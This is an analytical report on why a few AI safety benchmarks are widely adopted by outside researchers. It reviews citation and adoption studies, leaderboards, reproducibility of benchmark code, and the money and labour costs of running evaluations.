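# Which design features lead outside researchers to use an AI safety benchmark

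## What a safety benchmark is and what counts as uptake

An AI safety benchmark is a standard test of how likely an AI model is to cause harm or help a person cause it. Researchers give the model a fixed set of tasks, score its responses by a fixed rule, and compare the result with other models' results. Since 2018, universities, non-profits and companies have published about two hundred of these tests, on subjects that range from gender bias to knowledge of chemical weapons. Outside researchers, meaning people who neither wrote the benchmark nor work in its authors' group, seem to rely on only a few of them. Benchmark makers tend to attribute this to design, saying that some tests are easier to run or quote than others. This report examines whether they are right.

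### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose a benchmark's tasks are ten questions about household medicines. Six are ordinary, such as how long to wait between two doses of paracetamol. The other four are about how to poison a relative without a doctor noticing. Under the scoring rule, a model gets one point for each ordinary question it answers correctly and one for each poisoning question it refuses, so scores run from 0 to 10. Model A scores 8.

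A's score of 8 is hard to interpret without reference results, the scores that a benchmark's makers publish for comparison. A program that refused everything would score 4, and one that answered everything accurately would score 6. If last year's best model scored 7 and a careful pharmacist scores 10, then A does better than either blanket policy, improves slightly on last year's best model, and has two points left to gain.

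The scoring rule matters as much as the questions do. If A lost both its points by answering poisoning questions, then somebody who ignores the six ordinary questions and counts only refusals of the other four would report 50% where the original rule gives 80%, for exactly the same answers. (Real benchmarks have this problem too: the label "safety score" covers several different calculations, as Solanke found in *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks.)

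*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) adds that a benchmark is a framework that a community shares, in which the top scorers count as the state of the art. By this standard, the ten questions about medicines are only a candidate benchmark until other people start using them. Researchers use the word more loosely, for any test published in the hope that others will use it.

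### Safety and capability

A safety benchmark measures how likely a model is to cause or permit harm, while a capability benchmark measures how able the model is. MMLU, a familiar capability benchmark, is a large set of multiple-choice exam questions across dozens of subjects. Yu and colleagues call capability benchmarks descriptive and safety benchmarks normative, and they illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 is more coherent and knowledgeable than the much older GPT-2, but it may be worse in the normative sense because it could help somebody design a weapon, which GPT-2 isn't capable enough to do.

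The medicine test shows the same thing on a small scale. A model that answers all ten questions accurately scores 10 for pharmacological accuracy but 6 under the safety rule. The same answers get different scores because the two marking schemes define a good answer differently.

That makes the answer key harder to write. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm, and that his expert annotators needed group training and several rounds of labelling. Most makers simplify, and the medicine test is crude in the same way. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 test for risks that the makers picked in advance, and 166 rely mainly or wholly on the share of responses that pass or fail.

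Whether a benchmark counts as a safety test or a capability test also depends on who is reporting. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats falsehoods that many humans believe. In *SafetyPrompts*, a review of open safety datasets, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues count it as a safety test but note that AI companies often present it as a capability test.

### Five levels of uptake

Uptake is the use of a benchmark by people who did not make it. Bommasani (2023) argues in *Evaluation for Change* that a small group can write an evaluation, but it has no power to change anything until others choose to adopt it. Because use varies widely, it helps to separate it into five levels.

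Citation is the weakest form of uptake. A researcher mentions the benchmark's paper, perhaps only in a list of related work. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing whether an attack can break down a model's refusals, has more than 2,600 citations by Solanke's count. But the paper that introduced AdvBench also introduced an influential attack method, and we can't tell from the total how many papers cite it for the requests and how many for the attack.

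Next, people star or download the code. A star on GitHub, the site where most AI researchers share their code, is a public bookmark that takes one click. A download at least puts the files on someone's machine. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses stars and citations as stand-ins for adoption because no central record exists of which benchmarks researchers use. The two measures agree only moderately.

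Most people would say an outsider uses a benchmark when they run a model through its tasks and get a score. These runs are hard to observe because they leave no public trace unless someone publishes them. A community repository of evaluation results called Every Eval Ever has begun to record them. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) describes the repository's question-by-question results, which cover 36 benchmarks and 165 models. Only 15% of the possible model-benchmark pairs have results, and the median model has results on five benchmarks. A missing result may just mean that nobody contributed it, and the collection includes capability tests, so these figures can't show how often people run safety benchmarks. The record-keeping is also still immature. The tally of runs by model in *Every Eval Ever* (2026) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet under two spellings, with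 610 runs under one and 604 under the other.

A benchmark becomes a target when researchers design new methods to improve scores on it. Bommasani considers an evaluation successful when later research makes progress on it. The classic case is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In 2012 the neural network AlexNet did so well on it that much of the field switched to deep learning. A group makes a safety benchmark a target if it trains a model differently to lower its rate of harmful answers and presents the lower rate as its main result, but not if it only runs the benchmark once to fill a column in a table.

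Last, an AI company may report its model's score when it releases the model. Release is the time to look for these scores, because companies seldom publish such results later. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers published 1,302 results from their own social-impact evaluations when they released the model (87% of the total) and 191 afterwards.

Companies are choosy about what they report. Röttger and colleagues looked at the 29 model releases behind the top 50 entries of a popular ranking in July 2024. Thirteen reported no safety evaluation at all. Of the 144 open safety datasets in the review, only 14 turned up in any release, and six of those turned up once. TruthfulQA led with eight releases, followed by BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, with six. (The review's datasets run to December 2024, so some came out too late for any of these releases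 to use.)

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found much the same in a later group of seven models. Almost all the developers reported results on common capability tests such as MMLU and SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real software problems. The report's table for nine safety and responsible-AI benchmarks was mostly blank, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of them. Some release documents do still include outside tests. Anthropic gave BBQ its own section in a model report of June 2026. In September 2026 it reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads.

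### Why the levels come apart

A benchmark can have high uptake at one level and low uptake at another because different people act at each level, for different reasons and with different effort and risk. An academic can cite a benchmark in one sentence, but running it may take days. Reporting a score takes a company little computing, but a bad score can then be publicly compared with its rivals' scores. AdvBench is widely cited but is not among the five open safety datasets that Röttger and colleagues found most often in model releases.

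A test can also stay in release documents for years after researchers have built better ones. Those five datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the datasets in the review came out in 2023 or later. One of them, RealToxicityPrompts, has a model finish a snippet of text, a format that suits the language models of 2020 much better than chatbots. One reason such tests persist, according to Bommasani, is that developers want to compare a new model with earlier ones, and when an earlier model is closed or laborious to retest, the easiest comparison is on benchmarks it already has scores for.

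Companies may also run benchmarks and keep the results private, or not use published benchmarks at all. Stanford HAI notes that the leading developers test their models internally but rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks. The industry researchers interviewed by Li and colleagues made decisions that mattered to their companies using user logs, user feedback and red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its faults) rather than published benchmarks. We can't tell how common this is from five people recruited largely through the interviewers' own networks. A benchmark's maker may also know little about its uptake. One interviewee had put his benchmark on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, and presented it at a conference, but still could not tell whether anyone had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving it, but lost the incentive without feedback.

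### How few get used

Solanke's catalogue lists 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. Solanke rates 7 of them (under 4%) "Popular" and marks the GitHub repositories of 137 (70%) as stale.

Solanke rates benchmarks by complexity as Low (26), Medium (94) or High (68), but the same scale includes a fourth tier, Popular (7), which overrides the others. A benchmark is rated Popular if it has "clear community-standard status or strong verified citation traction". The paper sets no minimum number of citations and does not explain how to recognise a community standard. The count of 7 is therefore a judgement about reputation and citations, and it does not show how many outsiders have run the other 188.

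The paper does not define "stale" either. A repository might receive no updates because its makers have abandoned it, or because a fixed set of questions needs no changes. The interviews by Li and colleagues suggest neglect. Four of the five makers had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to, citing cost and lack of incentive.

The exact totals are unreliable because the catalogues use different inclusion criteria (Röttger and colleagues leave out tests that use images, for instance). They differ even on whether the field was growing in 2024. Solanke counts a peak of 57 new benchmarks in 2023 and an 18% fall the next year, while Röttger and colleagues count 43 new datasets in 2023 and 59 in 2024. Still, two separate teams counting different kinds of uptake found it in 7 out of 195 cases and 14 out of 144, a tenth or less each time.

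### Five proposed explanations

Five design features come up as explanations for why a few benchmarks get through.

- **Ease of running:** an outsider can get a score without days of setup and debugging.
- **A single headline score:** the results come down to one number that people can remember and quote.
- **A public leaderboard:** anyone can look up a ranked list and see which model or method is ahead.
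- **Compatibility with common models and software:** the benchmark works on the models researchers already use, and inside an evaluation framework, which is shared software such as Inspect or lm-evaluation-harness that runs many benchmarks through one interface.
- **A link to capability progress:** scores improve as models become more able, so people who are working on general ability have a reason to care about them.

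Two essays by benchmark makers argue for most of this list. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, drafted in 2022, is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research non-profit, and Thomas Woodside, its first employee. Jason Wei, previously at Google Brain, wrote *Successful language model evals* in 2024 while at OpenAI. Wei considers an eval (short for "evaluation") successful only if breakthrough papers use it and the community trusts it, so a benchmark could collect thousands of citations and still not meet his definition.

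Hendrycks made MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Wei made two evals that Anthropic and Google have both used. Most of their experience is with capability benchmarks. Wei's essay opens with five successful benchmarks, which test language understanding, exam knowledge, mathematics and coding. None of the five is a safety benchmark, and two are Hendrycks's own, so where the essays agree, their agreement is based partly on the same few successes.

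## Two statistical studies of which benchmarks get used

Hendrycks, Woodside and Wei drew most of their lessons from benchmarks that had already succeeded. Successes alone can't show whether a feature matters, because benchmarks that nobody used might have had the same feature. Two research groups have compared successes with failures. One compared popular and unpopular datasets in computer vision and language processing. The other tried to run 31 safety benchmarks and checked which ones had more citations. Together they tested two of the five proposed features, a public leaderboard and ease of running.

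### Popular and unpopular datasets

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used data from Papers With Code, a website that collected published AI results and ranked them for each benchmark. The study included 3,765 benchmarks with at least one result, 2,447 in computer vision and 1,318 in natural language processing. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. Three is a low threshold, since one of the results is probably the makers' own.

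Use was also concentrated. Among language datasets whose first results dated from 2018, the top 22% accounted for as many papers as the rest combined. Across all years, the top 10% of language datasets matched the rest, as did the top 5% of vision datasets.

To see what set the popular datasets apart, the researchers ranked the 2018 group by how many papers reported results on each. They then compared the attributes of ten heavily used and ten barely used datasets from each field, 40 in all. Even the heavily used datasets had only 9 to 22 papers each, and the barely used ones had 1 to 3.

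| Attribute | 20 popular datasets | 20 unpopular datasets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated leaderboard | 35% | 0% | 0.002 |
| Types of task (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Sub-benchmarks (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.015 |
| First or last author at a top company or university | 50% | 20% | 0.024 |
| Institutions among the authors (median) | 2 | 1 | 0.310 |
| Part of a competition | 10% | 15% | 0.322 |

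The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the attribute had nothing to do with popularity. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the differences in the first four rows are significant and those in the last two are not. Ott and colleagues also list a seventh attribute, publication at a top conference or in a top journal, and explain why they expect it to matter, but they report no result for it.

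### How strong the leaderboard result is

The leaderboard row has the smallest p-value and is the only one directly relevant to the five features. Seven of the 20 popular datasets had a dedicated leaderboard, and none of the unpopular ones did.

The published p-value of 0.002 comes from a t-test, which compares averages and suits yes-or-no data poorly when the groups are this small. An exact calculation is easy enough. Suppose leaderboards have nothing to do with popularity, and somebody hands out seven of them at random among the 40 datasets. The first lands on a popular dataset with probability 20/40, the next with probability 19/39, and so on down to 14/34 for the seventh. Multiplying the seven fractions gives 0.0042, or about 1 in 240. (This is Fisher's exact test, in its one-sided form.)

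The researchers tested seven attributes, which raises the chance that at least one would look impressive by luck. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, which gives 0.029, still below the usual 0.05 threshold. However, this figure counts only differences in the predicted direction. If the researchers would also have counted it as a finding had leaderboards been more common among the unpopular datasets, the corrected p-value is 0.058, slightly above the threshold.

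The evidence favours a real association, but a single dataset could also have changed that conclusion. If just one of the 20 unpopular datasets had had a leaderboard, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.022 before correction and 0.15 after.

Even if the association is real, a dataset doesn't need a dedicated leaderboard to be popular, since 13 of the 20 popular datasets had none. The researchers compared only the two ends of the ranking, so it is hard to say how much difference a leaderboard would make to an ordinary dataset. Ott and colleagues also point out that a leaderboard may be a sign of a more polished and user-friendly dataset, in which case some of the popularity is due to the dataset being easy to run.

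Another problem is how they counted use. Papers With Code was itself a leaderboard site, and by the researchers' own estimate it held only about a third of record-setting results. Authors who like competing on rankings were presumably more likely to get their results onto it, which would make the datasets that attract them look more popular than they were. The bias could also run the other way, if researchers who had already submitted to a dataset's own leaderboard didn't bother with a second one. Nobody has measured which effect is bigger.

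The remaining significant rows are weaker. After the same correction, the p-value is 0.049 for task types and 0.105 for sub-benchmarks. The count of task types also includes tasks that the makers never planned, so the variety may be a result of the popularity. A dataset that 14 papers use has many more chances to pick up a second task than one that two papers use. For top institutions, the comparison is 10 datasets against 4. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.048, which becomes 0.34 after correction, so on this sample alone the difference could easily be luck.

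Based on these results, Ott and colleagues advise benchmark makers to set up a leaderboard, preferably on Papers With Code. They also advise reporting several measures instead of combining them into one number, because people over-optimise for single numbers. This goes against the idea that a single headline score helps attract users, but they didn't test that idea.

The 40 datasets came from vision and language research in 2018, when a typical user was training a model for one task, such as labelling images or answering questions about a passage. None of this was specific to safety, and someone choosing a jailbreak test for a chatbot may care about quite different things.

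### Trying to run 31 safety benchmarks

Chu and colleagues searched for every safety benchmark paper on three topics that appeared between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and November 2024, and found 31. Twelve were about jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safeguards), thirteen about hallucination (confident false statements), and six about prompt injection.

Chu and colleagues then tested whether the code ran. Two doctoral researchers, one junior and one senior, independently downloaded each available repository to a server with four high-end graphics processors, followed the instructions and ran the example scripts. If a script still didn't work after four hours of setup and debugging, they marked it as not runnable. When the two researchers got different results, Chu and colleagues kept the better one. The testing took more than 220 hours.

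They report that 68% of the benchmarks ran, and that 39% ran without modification. Converted back into papers, the results look like this:

| What happened | Papers (of 31) |
|---|---|
| Ran as supplied | 12 |
| Ran after the testers changed something | 9 |
| Did not run within four hours | 3 |
| No code to run | 7 |

Four of the seven papers in the last row had no accessible repository, and three had repositories with data but no code. The 39% in the study's abstract is a share of all 31 papers, including these seven, although the abstract describes it as the share of benchmark repositories that run without modification. Of the 24 repositories that did contain code, half ran as supplied and 21 ran in the end, which is a much better record than the abstract suggests.

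Testers with experience of language models still needed an average of about two hours to get from the start of debugging to a first successful run. The usual problems were software libraries in the wrong version and file paths that existed only on the makers' own machines. Only five of the 24 repositories had flawless installation guides.

Besides being inconvenient, such faults can lead researchers to run different code for the same benchmark. For example, OpenAI changed the interface of its Python library in version 1.0, and code written for the old interface stopped working. Twenty-one of the 27 repositories used the library, and six of those had problems with versions. When the two testers hit these failures, one rewrote the calls to the library, and the other wrote a wrapper around them or patched the library itself. Both got the benchmark running. Two papers that report scores on the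 same benchmark could also have used different code without either mentioning it.

### Which safety benchmarks collected citations

Chu and colleagues then asked which of the 31 benchmarks had more uptake. Their main measure was citations per day since release, excluding self-citations. The benchmark papers averaged 0.095 a day, or about 35 a year.

They also collected 382 other papers on the same three topics as a control group, to compare benchmark papers with the rest of the field. Benchmark papers tended to have more GitHub stars, for example, but not significantly more citations. The controls can't help explain why one benchmark does better than another, so the sample for that question is still 31.

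The benchmarks whose code ran had significantly more citations per day than those with no accessible code (p = 0.004). The difference was also significant for benchmarks whose code ran as supplied (p = 0.005), but not for those whose code ran only after changes. Chu and colleagues conclude that the research community is pragmatic and rewards code that works.

The comparisons don't fully support that conclusion. Both significant results compare working code with no accessible code, a group of seven papers at most. Comparing code that ran with code that failed, or code that ran as supplied with code that needed fixing, is a better test of whether ease of running matters, but neither comparison found a significant difference. Only three papers had code that failed, so the first comparison had almost no chance of finding one. The second compared 12 papers with 9. By a standard power calculation,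 groups of that size will miss a difference more than half the time if it is smaller than about 0.9 standard deviations, which is already large.

Safety benchmarks whose code ran without modification had significantly more citations than those without code. Benchmarks whose code needed modification did not, but the two groups with code may barely differ from each other, even though only one passed the significance threshold. The data therefore leave open whether saving users from debugging makes any difference. Even the simpler test of whether papers that made their code and data available had more citations gave a p-value of 0.058, slightly above the threshold.

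Code quality had no detectable relationship with citations. The researchers scored each repository with Pylint, a program that checks Python code against a coding standard, and measured its complexity, its maintainability and how often the makers updated it. None of these measures correlated significantly with uptake. With 27 repositories, however, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant even before any correction for multiple tests, and Chu and colleagues did correct for them. A modest benefit from tidy code would probably have gone unnoticed. (They show that their sample was large enough to detect medium-sized differences between benchmarks and controls, but that calculation doesn't cover the correlations within the 31.)

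They also surveyed 42 researchers who had worked on language model safety. Thirty-six said they would accept code that ran after some debugging, and 32 said they typically spend less than two hours checking whether a repository is usable. Since the average successful run took the testers about two hours, many of these researchers might have given up on a typical benchmark before it worked. Twenty of the 42 said that better code made them more willing to cite a paper, but the citation figures show no sign of this, so the survey answers may not match what researchers do when writing a paper.

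The strongest result was Chu and colleagues' correlation between a paper's citations per day and the highest h-index among its authors, which is not a design feature. (A researcher with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each.) The rank correlation was 0.71, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. With 31 papers, the plausible range is roughly 0.45 to 0.85, and even the low end is substantial. Industry involvement, region and publication status had no significant relationship with citations per day.

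The researchers note that these correlations can't establish a cause. Prominent authors may attract attention whatever they publish, or they may make better benchmarks. They might also be more likely to release working code, in which case the two main findings would partly be the same finding. Prominence was not associated with higher code-quality scores, but those scores don't measure whether the code runs. Two exploratory regressions in an appendix try to separate the influence of several factors, but neither includes that one. With eight factors and only 31 papers in each, they would be too unstable to settle the question even if they did. In one, for example, a higher author h-index goes with more citations, while a higher total citation count for the same authors goes with fewer.

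### What a citation count leaves out

Neither study counted actual use, which makes both harder to interpret. Ott and colleagues came closer by counting papers that reported a result. Chu and colleagues relied on citations because there was no central record of use.

While checking how complete Papers With Code was, Ott and colleagues collected some of the best evidence on how often papers that cite a dataset report results on it. They picked 20 datasets at random, found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them, and read a random 365 of the citing papers. Although the datasets were highly cited, only a small fraction of the papers they read reported any result on the dataset they cited, and 14 (3.8%) reported a new record. The paper doesn't give the total number that reported results, so the exact share is unknown.

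The estimate that Papers With Code held a third of the records comes from the same sample. Scaling up from 14 papers implies about 291 record-setting papers in the whole collection, and the site had 95 of them. Because the estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a little over a half.

*LAND* (2026) suggests where the extra citations come from. It tracked citations to 423 datasets in neuromorphic engineering, a field that builds sensors and chips modelled on the nervous system. The typical paper cited one dataset, but most of each year's citations came from large review papers that listed many. Researchers writing a review can cite dozens of datasets without opening any of them. AI safety research also has many reviews, but nobody has done the same count there.

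Citations also depend on age, venue, the size of the field and fashion, as *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) warns about its own list of benchmarks. GitHub stars are unreliable for a different reason: some older benchmarks have no official repository, and others got one long after release. Among the 31 safety benchmarks, the rank correlation between citations and stars was only 0.47, which suggests that at least one of them doesn't track use closely.

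Citation counts include papers that mention a benchmark without running it, so the two main findings of Chu and colleagues might understate the importance of ease of running and overstate that of reputation. Someone who only cites a benchmark in a list of related work never finds out whether the code runs. If most citations are of that kind, working code could matter a great deal to the few people who run the benchmark and barely affect the total. The correlation with prominence may be too high, since a well-known name can earn a benchmark a mention in a literature review without persuading anyone to run it. Without counts of actual runs, nobody can say how large these errors are.

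### Counting reports and runs

Several groups have since measured use more directly. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) rejected stars, downloads and citations as measures of a benchmark's influence. Instead, they recorded which benchmarks had scores in the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. They started with 416 candidates and had 158 left after dropping those with scores for fewer than three models and merging different versions of the same test.

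Zhu and colleagues' adoption score gives more weight to stronger models. Suppose only three models exist, with ability ratings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and only the first and third have reported results on a benchmark. Their ratings add up to 1.4 of the total 2.0, a share of 0.7, and the benchmark's adoption score is the square root of that, 0.84. To avoid circularity, the researchers leave out a benchmark's own results when they rate models to calculate its score.

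Adoption correlated only weakly with how well a benchmark separates models and with how much room it leaves for improvement. AIME 2025, a set of problems from a mathematics competition, had scores for 61 models, although the best ones had nearly run out of room to improve. SWE-Lancer, which tests models on real freelance programming jobs, separated models better than almost any other test and left plenty of room for improvement. Yet its adoption score was 0.18, meaning that models with reported scores on it made up only about 3% of the total ability.

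This fits the pattern in the safety study, where tidier code did not bring more citations. In both studies, people don't seem to choose benchmarks mainly on technical merit. But Zhu and colleagues don't record whether a benchmark has a leaderboard or how hard it is to run. They also dropped every benchmark with fewer than three models, which removed most of the failures that a study of uptake needs to include. And their collection covers benchmarks in general, with mathematics, coding and reasoning prominent.

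Other researchers have started to treat release reports as the sign that a benchmark matters. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) took part of its sample from the benchmark tables in five recent release reports, including those for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The paper's reasoning was that developers rely on a test if several of them pick it independently. This method works for capability tests, which nearly every release includes.

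Counting public benchmarks works less well for safety, because there is little to count. In the review by Röttger and colleagues, only 16 releases gave any safety results, and 11 of those used private data that the developer did not disclose, so the count misses much of the testing that companies do. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* found similar gaps in 186 reports by developers. Depending on the category of social impact, between 50% and 92% of the reports contained no evaluation.

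*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the central record that Chu and colleagues lacked. It combines the results in Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, giving about 102,000 reported results on 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models. These results cover less than 3% of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. For 98.2% of the pairs that do have a result, only one party has reported it.

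A database like this could show how many separate organisations have run each benchmark, which is much closer to uptake than a citation count. Reuel and colleagues built it to check how well people document their evaluations, and they don't relate a benchmark's use to its design. Thirty organisations contributed the results, so others may have used a benchmark that is missing from the database.

A better test for safety benchmarks may not need much new data. Röttger and colleagues have published a spreadsheet with 23 pieces of information on each of their 144 datasets, and they know which 14 appeared in model releases. A researcher would still have to find out which of the 144 had a leaderboard when they came out and which had code that ran. The researcher could then compare the 14 with the other 130, measuring uptake by appearance in model releases instead of by citations.

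## Ease of running

Ease of running depends on how much money and effort an outside researcher needs to get from a benchmark's paper to a score they trust. Chu and colleagues tested one part of this, whether a benchmark's example scripts ran.

### What an outside user pays for

| Cost | What it covers | When the user pays |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | Software versions, file paths, isolated environments for agents to work in | Once, and again when something breaks |
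| Access to data | Permissions, private test questions | Usually once |
| Computing | Graphics processors, or the fees AI companies charge for using their models | Every run |
| Grading | Human raters, or a second model that scores the answers | Every run |
| Human labour | Choosing a test, reading responses, investigating odd scores | Mostly at the start |

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes how much work it took to run BBQ, a test of social bias. The company spent months comparing such tests before it was convinced that BBQ was a good one. It couldn't find working public code for BBQ, so one of its best engineers spent an uninterrupted week writing and testing an implementation. Some models then got a bias score of 0, which means no bias on BBQ's scale from −1 to 1. This looked like progress until a colleague who had helped create BBQ asked whether the models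 were answering the questions. They weren't, so the scores were useless as a measure of bias.

Even the results of a simple multiple-choice test need checking. GPQA-Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on new models, reports that evaluators now write their own code for it, with different prompts and settings, instead of using the code released with it. Hosting companies, which many researchers use to reach open models, cause a bigger problem. When Epoch AI ran the same questions on the same models through different hosts, some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing, which lowered the scores. Evaluators therefore have to reproduce known scores before they can trust a new one.

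Access is a problem when makers keep the test questions private, usually so that models can't see them in training. Wei says this adds a lot of friction. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, report that there is no standard way to access private questions, so even a team that maintains more than 70 public evaluations struggles to get results on them. Anthropic found that certain national-security evaluations also needed testers with security clearances, who may be unable to share everything they learn with the developer.

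A benchmark can have tidy code or easy questions and still be hard to run. PaperBench, OpenAI's test of whether agents can replicate machine-learning papers, would cost thousands of dollars per run however tidy its code was. Chu and colleagues found no detectable relationship between tidy code and citations. BBQ took an engineer a week to get running, even though its questions are short and about everyday situations. GPQA-Diamond is simple to run despite its hard questions.

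### Why convenience might decide uptake

Researchers often need results on several tests before a deadline, and most of those surveyed by Chu and colleagues will spend less than two hours on a repository. Every new user also has to repeat the setup. BBQ took about two person-years to build, so if each outside group needs a week to get it working, a hundred groups will spend roughly two more person-years on setup.

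A researcher who gives up on one benchmark usually has alternatives. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 200 test suites for agents since 2024, about as many as all the safety benchmarks in Solanke's catalogue. If one suite won't install, another may be good enough for the researcher's paper, so a small difference in convenience could change which suite many researchers use.

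The argument that ease of running drives use is weakest when a benchmark has no close substitute, because someone who needs one particular measurement will put up with a good deal of trouble to get it. The benchmark's developers may also run it for the user. Wei usually offers to run his evals on other people's models. The Stanford group behind HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, ran it on Anthropic's models for the company. Anthropic didn't need to do any significant engineering, but it could wait months for results on a new model.

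Hendrycks and Woodside make the stronger claim in the Center for AI Safety essay that a benchmark's qualities multiply, so one bad quality can prevent it from having any impact. If ease were a number from 0 to 1 that multiplied the number of users, raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 would bring nine times as many users, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 would bring only 11% more. If they are right, inconvenience can keep a benchmark from being used, but extra convenience adds few users to one that is already easy to run.

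### BIG-bench and its smaller successor

BIG-bench is the standard example of a good benchmark that was too much work to run. More than 450 authors contributed 204 tasks, on subjects from science to social reasoning. Wei calls it one of his favourite evals and thinks it provided a lot of information, but he also calls it "a great pain to run". Some tasks required the probabilities a model assigned to given answers, and others required the model to write an answer, so a full run needed two kinds of software. There were also too many subsets, and some had so many examples that they took a long time to run. Wei believes these difficulties are why BIG-bench was never widely used.

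Anthropic also found BIG-bench hard to run, and dropped it after one attempt. Installing it took significant engineering, even more than BBQ, and the company struggled to run all 204 tasks in a reasonable time. Speeding it up would have meant rewriting it, and working out which tasks mattered would have been a research project of its own. The engineers also found a bug in BIG-bench's cut-down version of BBQ, and only then realised that they would have to implement BBQ themselves.

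BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks from BIG-bench, came out four months after the original. Wei, who helped make it, says that the developers of Claude, Gemini and Llama all used it. The smaller package got more use, and since its tasks came from the same collection, this is close to a controlled comparison. The subject matter probably doesn't explain the difference, because Wei complains that tasks such as recommending films and closing brackets reveal little about a model's intelligence.

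The comparison doesn't isolate convenience, though, because the makers picked the 23 tasks for being hard. The smaller version therefore also left models more room to improve, which is attractive in itself. Wei is also judging his own benchmark. Anthropic's account is better evidence that inconvenience drives users away, because the company wanted to use BIG-bench, tried, and gave its reasons for stopping.

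### Human raters

Hendrycks and Woodside advise against building a benchmark that needs people to judge each new set of answers. Raters are expensive, and academics need approval from an ethics board before they can use them. Hendrycks and Woodside also think that a benchmark maker who has to ask people whether an answer is good probably hasn't worked out what good performance is. In their view, people can help write the benchmark, but it should need no human input after that.

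Anthropic's experience supports the point about cost. To compare two models, it paid crowdworkers to talk to both and choose the more helpful or harmless response. The company had to hire through contractors, build web interfaces and write careful instructions. The harmlessness tests also risked exposing workers to harmful material, and results varied with how creative and motivated the workers were.

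Yet in 2023 this was Anthropic's main form of human evaluation. A company can use raters for years to compare its own models because it controls who the raters are and what they are asked to do. An outside group with different raters can't be sure its scores are comparable, so relying on human raters is a bigger disadvantage for a shared benchmark than for a private one.

Benchmark makers now often use a model as the grader, which removes the need for ethics approval and most of the expense. The conceptual problem remains, because somebody still has to tell the model what a good answer is. Model grading can also be expensive. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of grading PaperBench with OpenAI's o3-mini at $66 per paper, or $1,320 for all 20 papers. With the larger o1, it would be about $830 per paper.

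### What a run costs

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word, with separate prices for the tokens a model reads and writes. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists prices from September 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10 and $0.40.

A 1,000-question multiple-choice test uses 205,000 tokens if each question takes 200 tokens to read and 5 to answer. SWE-bench Verified, an agent test with 500 problems, uses far more because an agent needs many steps for each problem and rereads most of its earlier work at every step. Epoch AI used between 100 and 150 million tokens per run with three older models. The comparison here is based on the low end of that range and on the assumption that the model writes 1 million of the 100 million tokens.

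| | 1,000 multiple-choice questions | 500 agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 200,000 | 99 million |
| Tokens written | 5,000 | 1 million |
| Cost on Claude Opus 4.1 | $3.38 | $1,560 |
| Cost on Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.02 | $10.30 |

The Opus figure for the agent test is too high because companies charge less for text the model has recently processed. If 80 million of the tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the total falls to $480. That is consistent with *EarlyEval* (2026), which puts one pass through SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars on frontier models. The multiple-choice figure is too low for a model that reasons before it answers. At 1,000 tokens of reasoning per question, it rises to about $78.

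Price matters more to researchers who use a benchmark to develop a method than to those who only report a score at release. Reporting a score takes one run per model, while developing a method may take dozens. Thirty runs on Opus would cost about $100 for the multiple-choice test without reasoning and $14,400 for the agent test.

The cost of running a benchmark varies widely. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks from nine agent benchmarks, or $1.84 per attempt. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that by April 2026, a full run of one of those benchmarks, GAIA, cost between $7.80 and $2,829, depending on the model and the software around it. Running PaperBench cost about $9,500. Because many groups couldn't afford that, OpenAI made a version that skips running the agent's code and costs about $4,200.

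Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so researchers need to repeat tests, which raises the cost. Running everything in the $40,000 study eight times would cost about $320,000. Shortening some question-and-answer suites has cut the computing they need by a factor of 100 to 200 while still ranking models in nearly the same order, but shortening agent tests cuts it by a factor of only 2 to 3.5.

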